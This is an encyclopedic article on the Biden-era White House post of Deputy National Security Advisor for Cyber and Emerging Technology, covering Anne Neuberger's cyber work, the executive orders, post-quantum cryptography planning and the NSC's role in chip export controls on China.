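# The White House Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology

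## Why the White House created the post

The Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology was a senior post on the White House staff under President Joe Biden. His transition team announced the post in January 2021, a week before he took office, and gave it to Anne Neuberger of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. She was the only person to hold the post, which Donald Trump's second administration abolished after she left in January 2025.

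The title joined two subjects with different histories. Cyber policy deals with attacks on computer networks and the defence against them. The White House lost its senior official for cyber policy in 2018, and a large Russian intrusion in 2020 made that gap hard to justify. "Emerging technology" is a looser term, which officials in Washington apply to artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computing, biotechnology and other technologies that seem likely to shift the balance of power between states. When Neuberger started work, people were still arguing about which part of the White House should handle it.

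### The National Security Council and its staff

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to help the president integrate domestic, foreign and military policy. The president chairs it, and the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, the treasury and energy sit on it by law. People also use "the NSC" to mean the White House staff that serves the council, or the meetings that staff runs, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Security Council* (2022). The deputy post was part of that staff.

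The national security adviser, a job Jake Sullivan held under Biden, heads that staff. Some of its members work permanently for the White House, and others are on loan from the departments. They work in teams called directorates, each covering a region or subject and usually led by a senior director. Deputy national security advisers rank between the senior directors and the adviser. The principal deputy handles all subjects, and a president may add other deputies for subjects that seem to need a more senior official.

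Much of the staff's work is getting departments to agree, through a series of increasingly senior meetings known as the interagency process. For example, a proposal to demand better security from companies that sell software to the government would normally start in an Interagency Policy Committee, where an NSC staff member chairs a meeting of officials at about the level of assistant secretary. Points they could not settle would go to the Deputies Committee, which brings together the second-in-command of each department, and then to the Principals Committee, where the department heads meet under the national security adviser. The president needs to settle only the hardest disputes.

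Biden set out his version of this committee hierarchy in a memorandum of February 4, 2021. The principal deputy chaired the Deputies Committee, ExecutiveGov reported, and Sullivan's designees chaired the committees below it. In *National Security Memorandum 2* (2021), the former NSC legal adviser John Bellinger listed the cyber deputy, Neuberger, among the officials who might attend the upper committees depending on the issue. Trump revoked Biden's memorandum in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) but kept the same three levels.

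A deputy national security advisor can call departments to a meeting, choose which paper they debate, and take a dispute to the president's closest aides. These powers give the deputy influence, because the other departments may settle a matter without one that stays away. But a deputy cannot give a department orders or spend its money.

The post also had no basis in law. In October 2022, the Congressional Research Service listed two NSC positions that Congress had established, one on religious freedom and one on foreign influence operations. Neuberger's was not among them. The Senate did not vote on her appointment, and the post had no budget beyond the NSC's annual appropriation. Defenders of this arrangement argue that a president is entitled to confidential advice from close staff. However, it leaves Congress with little oversight of such a post and allows any later president to drop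 it without anyone's approval.

### The loss of the cyber coordinator

Trump's first administration eliminated an earlier cyber post, the White House cybersecurity coordinator. The coordinator worked to keep federal cyber policy consistent and, according to Bing, in *Bolton eliminates White House cybersecurity coordinator position*, helped manage how the Pentagon's defensive and offensive cyber operations went ahead. Bing traces the job to the George W. Bush administration, but Johnson, in *Trump eliminates job of national cybersecurity coordinator*, credits Barack Obama with creating it in 2009.

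Rob Joyce, who had come from the NSA, left the cyber coordinator post on May 11, 2018, and four days later the White House confirmed that nobody would replace him. *White House eliminates cyber coordinator post* (Axios, 2018) pointed out that the NSC had lost both Joyce and Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser, since John Bolton became national security adviser in April. The official reason, which an NSC spokesman gave in *Trump scraps cyber czar post after first appointee leaves* (Walsh, 2018), was that fewer layers would mean less bureaucracy and more accountability. The spokesman added that the two remaining senior directors sat near each other and could coordinate in real time.

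Bolton's argument had some basis. The NSC staff had grown from about 50 people in the early 1990s to several hundred, and critics had long complained that junior White House staff were micromanaging the departments. Congress had capped the number of policy staff at 200 in the defence law for fiscal year 2017. But a coordinator is needed when departments disagree, and two directors of equal rank cannot overrule each other, even if they work in nearby offices.

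The decision drew immediate objections. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, could not see how losing the top cyber official made the country safer. Rosenzweig (2018) mocked the decision in *Cyber Incoherence*. Johnson quoted Chris Painter, who had run cyber diplomacy at the State Department under Obama, as saying that an official's place in the structure affects the "ability to drive decisions" and that every review of the question had recommended a higher place for cyber. Two House Democrats, Jim Langevin and Ted Lieu, introduced a bill to restore the job as the Senate-confirmed head of a National Office for Cyberspace.

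A president could satisfy Painter by appointing someone more senior to the NSC staff, but Langevin and Lieu wanted an office that a president could not remove so easily. By early 2021 Washington had done both. In the annual defence law that took effect at the start of that year, Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office separate from the NSC staff, with a Senate-confirmed head. The first director, Chris Inglis, was sworn in on July 12, as Sullivan mentioned the next day in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021). Neuberger therefore had nearly six months in the White House before ONCD, which would become a rival, had a confirmed director in office.

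### SolarWinds and the announcement

In December 2020 the government discovered that hackers had entered federal networks through software from the IT company SolarWinds. The Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Treasury departments were among the victims, and US intelligence agencies blamed Russia. President-elect Biden complained that the Pentagon had not briefed his team properly, and he called for leaders "at the highest level" to treat cyberattacks as a serious threat.

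News of the post broke on January 6, 2021. Politico's *Biden taps intelligence veteran for new White House cybersecurity role* (2021) described it as a reversal of the 2018 decision and expected Neuberger to concentrate on the Russian intrusion. A week later, The Hill's *Biden formally appoints NSA's Anne Neuberger to key national security position* reported that Biden's team had created the role after the SolarWinds discovery. Neither outlet quoted an official saying that the intrusion was the cause, and the transition's spokesperson would not discuss personnel with Politico. The link is a reasonable inference from the timing, Biden's own complaints and the reporters' judgment, but Biden's advisers may have meant to restore a senior cyber post anyway.

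The formal announcement came on January 13, in the Biden-Harris transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members*. It gave the title, called the position new, and mentioned threats ranging from cyber intrusions and attacks on the power grid to pandemics and terrorism. It did not list the job's duties or mention AI.

Neuberger had spent more than a decade at the NSA, where she was the first chief risk officer, helped oversee intelligence and cyber operations, and led the agency's work on election security. Since 2019 she had been its director of cybersecurity, a job that included sharing threat intelligence with companies and other agencies, and working on encryption that could resist a quantum computer.

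The post ranked one grade above the one that Bolton had cut. Joyce had been a special assistant to the president, according to the IAPP's *Trump administration scraps top cybersecurity position*. The host of a Council on Foreign Relations event introduced Neuberger as a deputy assistant to the president, the next grade up. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the new homeland security adviser, received the top grade, assistant to the president, in the January announcement.

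### Where technology policy should sit

The words "Emerging Technology" in the post's title related to a different argument. Shortly before Biden took office, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation released *Emerging Technology & The Future of The National Security Council*. The study, based on more than 25 interviews, described the NSC as "still playing catch-up" on technology. Brendan McCord and Zoe Weinberg then set out two possible solutions in Brookings' *How the NSC can better tackle emerging technology threats*.

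One option was to strengthen the NSC. Its staff had split technology issues between the cyber directorate and others, such as defence policy or strategic planning, and had not produced a coherent strategy. McCord and Weinberg described a deputy national security adviser for technology who would oversee both the cyber directorate and a new one for emerging technology. Some of the staff would also work for the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy, or the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office, so that security did not crowd out other concerns. The argument for this model is that no single department can weigh the military, diplomatic, commercial and ethical sides of a technology against one another. The arguments against it are that another deputy brings more meetings and more demands on the national security adviser's attention, and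 that "emerging technology" is a clumsy category. A disinformation campaign, for instance, may have more to do with a region's politics than with any new tool.

The alternative was to put the experts in the departments and give the NSC a small supporting role. Most people who understand a given technology already work in the departments, and a smaller NSC staff would be less tempted to run things itself. McCord and Weinberg thought this arrangement would be harder to set up but more likely to outlast a single administration. The elimination of the cyber coordinator post was already evidence that White House positions might not last.

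Biden chose a version of the NSC model. Of all the outside proposals, McCord and Weinberg's came closest to Neuberger's post in title and grade, but the similarity is weak evidence that it led to the post, since Biden's team had already begun some of the changes when McCord and Weinberg were writing. A separate directorate under Tarun Chhabra took up much of the technology competition with China, so no single deputy oversaw all of cyber and emerging technology.

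### Did the post answer the AI commission?

One possible source of the post is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress set up to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In October 2020, three months before the announcement, the NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) called for a White House technology council and a technology adviser.

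The commissioners, however, favoured a different arrangement from Neuberger's post. They argued that the NSC, the NEC and OSTP each had a fair claim to lead on technology and that each staff would tend to favour its own office's concerns, so somebody had to decide between them. In their view, only the president or vice president could make cabinet secretaries accept a decision that cut across security and economics; an assistant to the president might do it in theory, but few secretaries would put up with it in practice. As Schmidt told Defense One (2020), "it really matters how high you are in the organization". The NSCAI considered building up an existing body such as the NSC, but concluded that extra technical expertise there "will not resolve the challenge". It recommended a council under the vice president, with an assistant to the president in charge from day to day.

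Neuberger had been at work for about six weeks when the commission published its final report in March 2021. Even so, the commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council and a new Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of the NSCAI's report, said that the government still had no centre of power able to coordinate economic, security and science policy. An annex to the chapter contained an executive order ready for Biden to sign.

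| | Council in the NSCAI draft order | Post that Biden's team created |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Vice president as chair | A deputy under the national security adviser |
| Grade of the official in daily charge | Assistant to the president | Deputy assistant to the president |
| Members | Seven cabinet department heads, the budget director, the trade representative, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the heads of the main White House policy staffs | None; the deputy worked through the NSC's committees |
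| Staff | Its own | Part of the NSC staff |
| Set task | A National Technology Strategy every year, and agency budgets to match it | None in the announcement |
| Legal basis | Executive order | The president's choice of staff |

The draft order mentioned Neuberger's post once. Under section 2(d)(vii), the council would coordinate with the NSC "through the Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology" on technology matters that mainly concerned national security. This was meant to produce procedures that respected the NSC's legal responsibilities. The commissioners thus knew about the post and assigned it a liaison role. The deputy would not have a seat on the council, where the national security adviser would represent the NSC.

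*Trust the Process* (Schulman and Riikonen, 2021), an April 2021 report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, also urged Biden to appoint a deputy national security adviser for technology competition. The deputy would answer jointly to the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and would lead the writing of a national technology strategy with support from a dedicated office.

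None of these documents shows that the commission influenced the decision to create Neuberger's post, though it may have. According to Breaking Defense, Schmidt told reporters that the commission had both the Trump and Biden campaigns in mind and wanted the winner to be ready to act. Weinberg had worked for the commission before writing on how to reform the NSC. Biden's advisers could have read the October report, agreed with its account of the problem and chosen a simpler solution. But nobody involved is on record as saying so, and the post looks far more like a remedy for the 2018 elimination of the White House cybersecurity coordinator than like the council the commission proposed.

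Sullivan did not credit the commission for the post when he spoke at its own summit in July 2021. He said Biden had appointed the first deputy "solely dedicated to Cybersecurity and Emerging Technology" because the subject mattered so much to national security and needed a higher place in decisions. He made the remark while discussing cybersecurity, right after saying that Inglis had taken office, and mentioned the commission's report only when he turned to recruiting talented people from abroad.

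## Cyber security and quantum policy

Under Biden's memorandum of February 4, 2021, the deputy was a "situational attendee" of both the full National Security Council and its Principals Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service. The National Cyber Director, the COVID-19 coordinator and the climate envoy had the same status. The president's science adviser, by contrast, was a regular member of the council, and the homeland security adviser could chair the Principals Committee on homeland matters if Sullivan agreed. The memorandum shortened Neuberger's title to Deputy National Security Advisor for Cybersecurity, leaving out emerging technology.

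Earlier NSC staffs had split cyber policy between two senior directors, one for defence at home and one for offensive and international work, according to CyberScoop's *Michael Sulmeyer, who held cyber posts under Trump and Obama*. Under Neuberger, one senior director, an FBI agent on loan to the White House, chaired three important groups, according to his biography in IIoT Day's *Steven Kelly*. They were the cyber Interagency Policy Committee, the Cyber Response Group, which coordinated the government's reaction to serious attacks, and the vulnerabilities equities process, in which agencies decided whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for their own use.

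### SolarWinds and the May 2021 order

On February 9, 2021, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, called the response to the SolarWinds intrusion disjointed and asked for someone to lead it. The White House named Neuberger the next day. Pomerleau (2021) noted in *White House names leader for SolarWinds hack response after criticism* that officials said she had been in charge all along, but this had not been publicly known. If they were right, the senators' complaint did more to make her role public than to change who led the response.

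A week later Neuberger told reporters that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, out of some 18,000 organisations that had installed the tainted update. She also said an executive order was coming. In April the government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions.

Biden signed the order on May 12, 2021, days after a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. It dealt with the weakness behind SolarWinds, which was that agencies ran commercial software without knowing how its makers had built or protected it. A president has little power to regulate the software industry by executive order, but he can set conditions on what the government buys. Much of the text, in the Federal Register's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), therefore works through contracts:

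- Companies that supplied the government with IT services would have to report breaches to their customers and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. For the most severe incidents they would have three days at most.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write guidance on secure software development, and suppliers would have to attest that they followed it. They would also provide a "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components, so that a buyer who hears of a flaw in one component can check whether the program contains it.
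- Agencies had 60 days to plan a move to "zero trust", a design in which a network checks every request, even one from inside. They had 180 days to encrypt their data and to require a second proof of identity beyond a password.
- A new Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and private experts would investigate major incidents, starting with SolarWinds.

Agencies had to send progress reports on encryption and login security every 60 days to CISA, the president's budget office and the national security adviser. Any agency that missed the deadline had to explain why in writing. The reports were useful to White House staff, who could not give agencies orders but could see which ones were behind and ask about the delay.

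Agencies strengthened their own networks, but the rules for suppliers proved weak. The budget office introduced the attestations in September 2022, and a supplier could satisfy them largely by signing a form. Biden complained in January 2025 that some suppliers had given the attestations but still left "well-known exploitable vulnerabilities" in their products. The purchasing rule on incident reports was still only a proposal when he left office. The review board never published its study of SolarWinds and began instead with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

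### Ransomware and the attacks on Ukraine

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, or threaten to publish them, and demand payment. Many operate from Russia, beyond the reach of American police, and move their money through cryptocurrency exchanges in other countries. In October 2021 the NSC staff brought together the European Union and 31 countries, including the United States, for the first meeting of the International Counter Ransomware Initiative. Neuberger led the American side.

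The initiative had no treaty and could not compel its members to act. Different governments led its working groups. Australia, for example, was responsible for disrupting the gangs, and Britain for tracing illicit money. In 2023 most members endorsed a statement that national government bodies should not pay ransoms. By its October 2024 meeting the initiative had 68 members, including both countries and international organisations.

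More than doubling the membership in three years was a diplomatic achievement, and it gave investigators contacts in countries where they had none before. But the attacks continued, and in February 2024 a gang crippled Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Its parent company paid a ransom of $22 million. The 2023 statement did not cover private companies, which make most of the payments.

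Attributing the attacks on Ukraine took less negotiation. On February 15, 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, floods of junk traffic knocked the websites of Ukraine's defence ministry and two large state-owned banks offline. Governments are often slow to name the attacker in such cases because the evidence may reveal how they collected it, and the delay gives the attacker time to deny responsibility. On February 18, Neuberger announced at the White House that the United States had technical evidence linking the attacks to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, whose known infrastructure had been sending large volumes of traffic to Ukrainian addresses. Britain blamed the GRU the same day.

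The government had taken about four months to formally attribute the SolarWinds hack, but in this case it declassified evidence within days. That required quick agreement among the intelligence agencies, which is the kind of task the NSC staff exists to coordinate. The announcement left Russia little time to spread its own version, but there is no sign that it deterred anyone, and Russia invaded Ukraine six days later.

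### Salt Typhoon and the January 2025 order

In the autumn of 2024, American officials confirmed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into US telephone and internet companies. The hackers could see records of who had called whom for a large number of people, many of them around Washington. They had also listened to the calls or read the messages of a much smaller group of political and government figures. Neuberger said in early December that at least eight American companies had been breached, and she added a ninth on December 27.

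The White House called telecom executives to a meeting in November 2024, and CISA, the NSA and the FBI published advice in December on how to find the intruders and shut them out. Neuberger argued that voluntary measures had failed. At one company, she said, a single administrator account had controlled more than 100,000 routers, so whoever took over that account could move through much of the network. The NSC had no authority to regulate telephone companies, but the Federal Communications Commission did, and in January 2025 it ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. The commission withdrew the ruling in November 2025, under new leadership.

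Biden signed a second large cyber order on January 16, 2025, the day before Neuberger left. The order (Federal Register, 2025) calls China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" and was meant to fix the software rules of 2021. Suppliers would have to send CISA evidence along with their attestations. CISA would check a sample, and the National Cyber Director would publish the results, naming each supplier and software version. The director could also refer attestations that failed the check to the attorney general for possible legal action.

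Several other provisions would make an intrusion like Salt Typhoon less useful to a spy. Agencies were to encrypt their email connections and lookups of internet addresses. The budget office was to require end-to-end encryption by default for calls, video meetings and messages wherever the technology allowed. Only the people in a conversation can decrypt it, so a hacker inside the telephone company gets scrambled data. Agencies also had to publish digital records showing which networks may carry traffic for their internet addresses, which makes it harder for an attacker to divert that traffic. CISA would gain faster access to security data from agency computers so it could spot one intruder moving through several departments.

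Nearly all the deadlines fell after Biden's term, so the order's implementation depended on his successor. In June 2025 Trump removed the new attestation requirements but kept the core of the 2021 order, according to *Executive Order 14028 Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, a summary by the government software reseller Carahsoft. The provisions for testing suppliers' promises therefore never took full effect.

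### The water utilities

The clearest example of the post's limits is an attempt to protect drinking water. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, many of them small and without any cybersecurity staff. A hacker who reaches a system's controls could stop the pumps or change the chemical dosing. The administration began with voluntary goals for essential services, but Neuberger came to think these were not enough.

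Some industries already had a regulator with suitable powers. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration used its emergency authority to impose cyber rules on pipelines. No law clearly gave anyone the same authority over water systems. Persuading Congress to pass one would have been slow, so officials looked for authority in existing laws.

Officials chose the sanitary survey, a regular inspection that states carry out under the Safe Drinking Water Act and that covers a water system's equipment and operation, among other things. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the states that "equipment" included computerised controls, so inspectors must check their security and require utilities to fix serious weaknesses. Neuberger promoted the plan publicly alongside EPA officials.

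Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri challenged the EPA memorandum in a federal appeals court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that it created a new legal duty without the public notice and comment that a regulation requires. They also objected that sanitary inspectors knew little about computer networks and that small towns would bear the cost. The EPA replied that it was only interpreting an existing rule. The court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the court ruled on its legality.

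Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a control device at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The authority switched to manual operation, and the water stayed safe. The hackers had targeted devices exposed to the internet, many of which used a default password, a flaw that even an inspector with little training could have noticed. In March 2024, Sullivan and the head of the EPA wrote to state governors to ask for help.

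The interagency process worked as intended, in that the White House and the EPA agreed on what to do. But Congress had not clearly granted the legal power to do it, and the agreement did not win over the states whose inspectors would have to do the work.

### Preparing for quantum computers

Quantum policy was the most natural overlap between the cyber and emerging technology parts of Neuberger's job, because the main security worry about quantum computers is that they could break encryption. She had also worked on this problem at the NSA.

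Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. It depends on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, a widely used system, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. An attacker who could work out the two primes could read the messages, but the product is usually about 600 digits long, and no ordinary computer could find the primes of a number that size in any useful time.

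In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then the same four numbers repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Raising 2 to half that length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers take an extra step and sometimes a second try. Finding the length of the pattern is the hard part for an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could find it quickly, because it can process many powers in a single quantum state and make the repetition stand out. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which is also widely used.

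No quantum computer capable of breaking widely used encryption existed when Biden took up the issue. Some secrets were already at risk, though, because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a computer exists. Exposing a list of agents' names, for example, might still be dangerous in 20 years. Replacing encryption is also slow, because it is built into browsers, bank cards, satellites and weapons, and many organisations do not know everywhere they use it.

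Biden responded with National Security Memorandum 10, which the Federation of American Scientists lists under May 4, 2022. He aimed to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. Agencies had to list their vulnerable systems every year. NIST, which had been running a public competition for replacement algorithms since 2016, was to finish the new standards and work with industry on adopting them. The memorandum also covered research, training and the protection of American quantum technology from theft. The White House science office coordinated much of the research, so Neuberger mainly handled security.

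NIST published the first three standards for post-quantum cryptography in August 2024. They rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm can solve quickly. The White House estimated that civilian agencies would need about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035 to switch to post-quantum cryptography.

Biden's January 2025 order directed CISA to list the kinds of product for which post-quantum versions were widely available. Within 90 days of each listing, agencies were to start requiring post-quantum protection when they bought that kind of product. The order also gave agencies until January 2, 2030 to support version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security, the protocol that encrypts connections to secure websites. Post-quantum connections require that version. Trump's June 2025 order kept the list and the 2030 deadline but dropped the purchasing requirement.

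CISA published its list in January 2026. In June, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* re-established a National Manager for the systems that handle military and intelligence work, with authority to set minimum requirements for their cryptography. The NSA had already told buyers of those systems to expect post-quantum algorithms in new purchases from January 2027. By late 2026, the government had its standards and knew roughly what it could buy, but most of the replacement work remained to be done.

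### The overlap with the National Cyber Director

Biden chose Chris Inglis as the first National Cyber Director in April 2021. In *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on National Cyber Director*, Sullivan (2021) welcomed him to a "world-class cyber team" that already included Neuberger. It was less clear how the two would divide their work. By law, the director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy, and the duties listed in the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director* include emerging technology that affects cybersecurity.

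Before Inglis arrived, two members of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had proposed the new office, suggested how the deputy and the director could divide the work. In *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work*, Costello and Montgomery (2021) expected the deputy to write the national cyber strategy and the director to carry it out, with a say in agency budgets. In a crisis, the director would lead the defensive response and the deputy would coordinate the government's overall response. The director would know about offensive and intelligence operations but not help coordinate them. The commission had also wanted the director to run the Cyber Response Group, but once Biden had created Neuberger's post, Costello and Montgomery thought the two officials would more likely share that role.

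Inglis's office wrote the national strategy that Biden issued in March 2023, while Kelly, on the NSC staff, chaired the Cyber Response Group. The NSC staff also kept responsibility for much of the defensive policy. Neuberger "essentially ran cyber policy" under Biden, according to The Record's *White House cyber director's office set for more power under Trump*.

Mark Montgomery and James Lewis, a longtime cyber policy expert in Washington, told The Record that Neuberger's team concentrated on defence, which Congress had meant the national cyber director to oversee. Their complaint fits the division of responsibilities that Montgomery had described in 2021. Brian Harrell, a Homeland Security official in Trump's first term, said that CISA, the NSA, the NSC and ONCD had communicated badly. His complaint is harder to assess, because he gave no example and was no longer in government at the time.

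There is also a case for the way Neuberger worked. Montgomery said that her close relationship with Sullivan let her win support for cyber initiatives quickly. His view carries some weight because he had helped create the rival office and had no obvious reason to favor her. Costello and Montgomery had warned in 2021 that the law gave the director few powers and that the job would depend on closeness to the president. Inglis left in February 2023, and the Senate did not confirm his successor, Harry Coker, until December. Coker had no personal relationship with Biden. A director with better access to Biden might have taken over more of the defensive work, regardless of what Neuberger wanted.

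Neuberger's access to Sullivan did not settle every argument. Lewis said other agencies objected when she pushed for more offensive cyber operations, such as breaking into an adversary's networks to disrupt them. "Anne had to wrestle with a very difficult interagency community," he told The Record. He did not name the agencies or their reasons. Intelligence officers commonly resist such plans because they may lose a source once the target notices the attack, and diplomats because they worry about retaliation. Neuberger may also have lacked Sullivan's backing. Montgomery said he had never heard Sullivan call for more offence.

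## AI policy and chip export controls

The "emerging technology" in Neuberger's title included artificial intelligence and advanced chips, which Biden's advisers saw as central to the rivalry with China. But a separate NSC team designed the limits on selling chips to China, and Biden's deputy chief of staff led much of the AI policy. Neuberger's role is clearest where AI affected cyber security.

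### The technology and national security directorate

Tarun Chhabra was senior director of the directorate for technology and national security, which was new under Biden. Some of its staff also worked for the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed 33 former Biden officials. Chhabra had been a Pentagon speechwriter and a planner on Obama's NSC staff, and then studied technology and China at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021), an NSC spokesperson's list of teams that would work on China included Chhabra's but not Neuberger's cyber team.

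In March 2021 Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, joined the White House as the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security, according to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*. He was also a deputy director of the science office and a deputy assistant to the president, the same grade as Neuberger. Within two months of her start, a second official of her rank had "technology" in his title. Matheny left in 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Chhabra had been a special assistant to the president, one grade below Matheny, according to ITIF's *Tarun Chhabra*. Chhabra later held both the coordinator's title and the higher grade, according to USCC's *Tarun Chhabra*.

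It is unclear whether Chhabra ever reported to Neuberger. The Carnegie Endowment's chart of the NSC shows Neuberger's post and the technology coordinator's as separate positions, and the two eventually held equal rank, so she is unlikely to have supervised him in the later years. Early on, he could have reported to Matheny, to Neuberger or directly to Sullivan.

The division of work is better documented. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* credits Chhabra with leading policy on export controls, investment limits and data security, and with coordinating strategy on AI, chips, biotechnology and quantum science. Neuberger's Hoover Institution biography lists cyber warfare first among the subjects for which she had "primary responsibility". Official biographies tend to be generous to their subjects, but the history of the chip controls supports Chhabra's.

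### Where the chip controls came from

Training a large AI model takes so many calculations that companies spread them across thousands of specialised chips. In 2022 the American company Nvidia designed the most sought-after ones, and TSMC made them in Taiwan using machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Ben Buchanan, then a scholar at CSET, argued in 2020 that progress in AI rests on algorithms, data and computing power. Governments can do little to stop algorithms and data from crossing a border, but advanced chips are physical goods that very few companies can make.

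In 2019 Trump's first administration barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence. Many kept supplying it from factories abroad, arguing that goods made there were not American exports. In 2020 the Commerce Department turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends American control to goods made anywhere if their production depends on American technology. The rule let Washington stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, because TSMC's factories used American tools.

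The NSCAI recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," Chris McGuire, who was leading the commission's research at the time, told The Wire China. CSET's scholars were making similar proposals. McGuire, Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra and Saif Khan, also of CSET, had all joined the administration by 2021. The commission's influence on the chip controls is much easier to trace than any influence on Neuberger's post, because some of the people who developed the idea went on to carry it out.

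Biden's team began work on controls for chipmaking machines during the transition and later added AI chips. McGuire and Chhabra, with the NSC's international economics team, identified the weak points in the supply chain and the legal powers that would apply to them. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra's group took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Chhabra also had to win over Commerce, which would write and administer the rule, and Defense, Energy and State, which help to review export licences.

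The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far they should go. The NSC team believed that computing power and AI ability would grow together exponentially, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. Treasury officials, backed by Secretary Janet Yellen, thought China would catch up anyway. They preferred to keep China dependent on American technology because this would give Washington leverage, and they feared that cutting it off would push it to build its own industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward Treasury's view.

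Chhabra answered this argument in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, after he had left government for Anthropic, an AI company that supports the controls. He said China buys a technology until it can make its own, then drives out the foreign supplier. On this view, continued sales would not have kept China dependent, and the controls would at least slow it down in the meantime. China's long record of industrial policy supports the first point. It is harder to judge how much the controls slowed China, since nobody can observe how far it would have got with unlimited American chips.

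The NSC's Principals Committee approved an internal technology strategy in the summer of 2021, and by early 2022 Biden had approved the chip export controls. He told his staff to keep them "surgical". Sullivan called the approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses and open trade in the rest. The narrow scope was also meant to discourage retaliation by showing Beijing that Washington could have gone further, as Sullivan explained in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). China still responded with limits on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, which Sullivan considered manageable.

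### The October 2022 rule

Two events sped up the decision. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then, in August 2022, China staged large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. Later that month, the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China.

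In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, delivered on September 16, Sullivan said the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips but now needed "as large of a lead as possible". The reasoning was that a buyer could combine enough older chips to match the power of newer ones, so a fixed lead gave less protection than it seemed to.

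The Commerce Department issued the rule on October 7. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called it "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The rule restricted sales to China of high-end AI chips, parts for supercomputers, and machines for making advanced chips. Officials would normally refuse a licence for the most sensitive items. The foreign direct product rule extended the limits on chips to companies in other countries.

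The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, kept its calculating speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. Alan Estevez ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, where hardly anyone on his team had ever made a semiconductor. In January 2025 he admitted in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* that "we didn't get the parameter exactly right".

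The equipment controls also depended on allied cooperation, because Dutch and Japanese companies could replace American suppliers. Both governments were reluctant to join, so the United States acted alone first. Estevez called this a "down payment" meant to show that Americans would bear some of the cost. In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to impose their own controls. These remained looser than the American ones, and the three governments kept arguing over which tools to cover and whether engineers could service machines already in China.

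Commerce tightened the rule in October 2023. Dropping the test for connection speed brought the A800 under the rule, and a new measure of computing power per unit of chip area stopped companies from avoiding the limit by using several smaller chips. Commerce had proposed letting Nvidia sell something close to the A800, but the other three departments and the White House refused. Sullivan followed the details himself. Estevez recalled Sunday afternoon phone calls with him and Raimondo about the numbers in a single rule.

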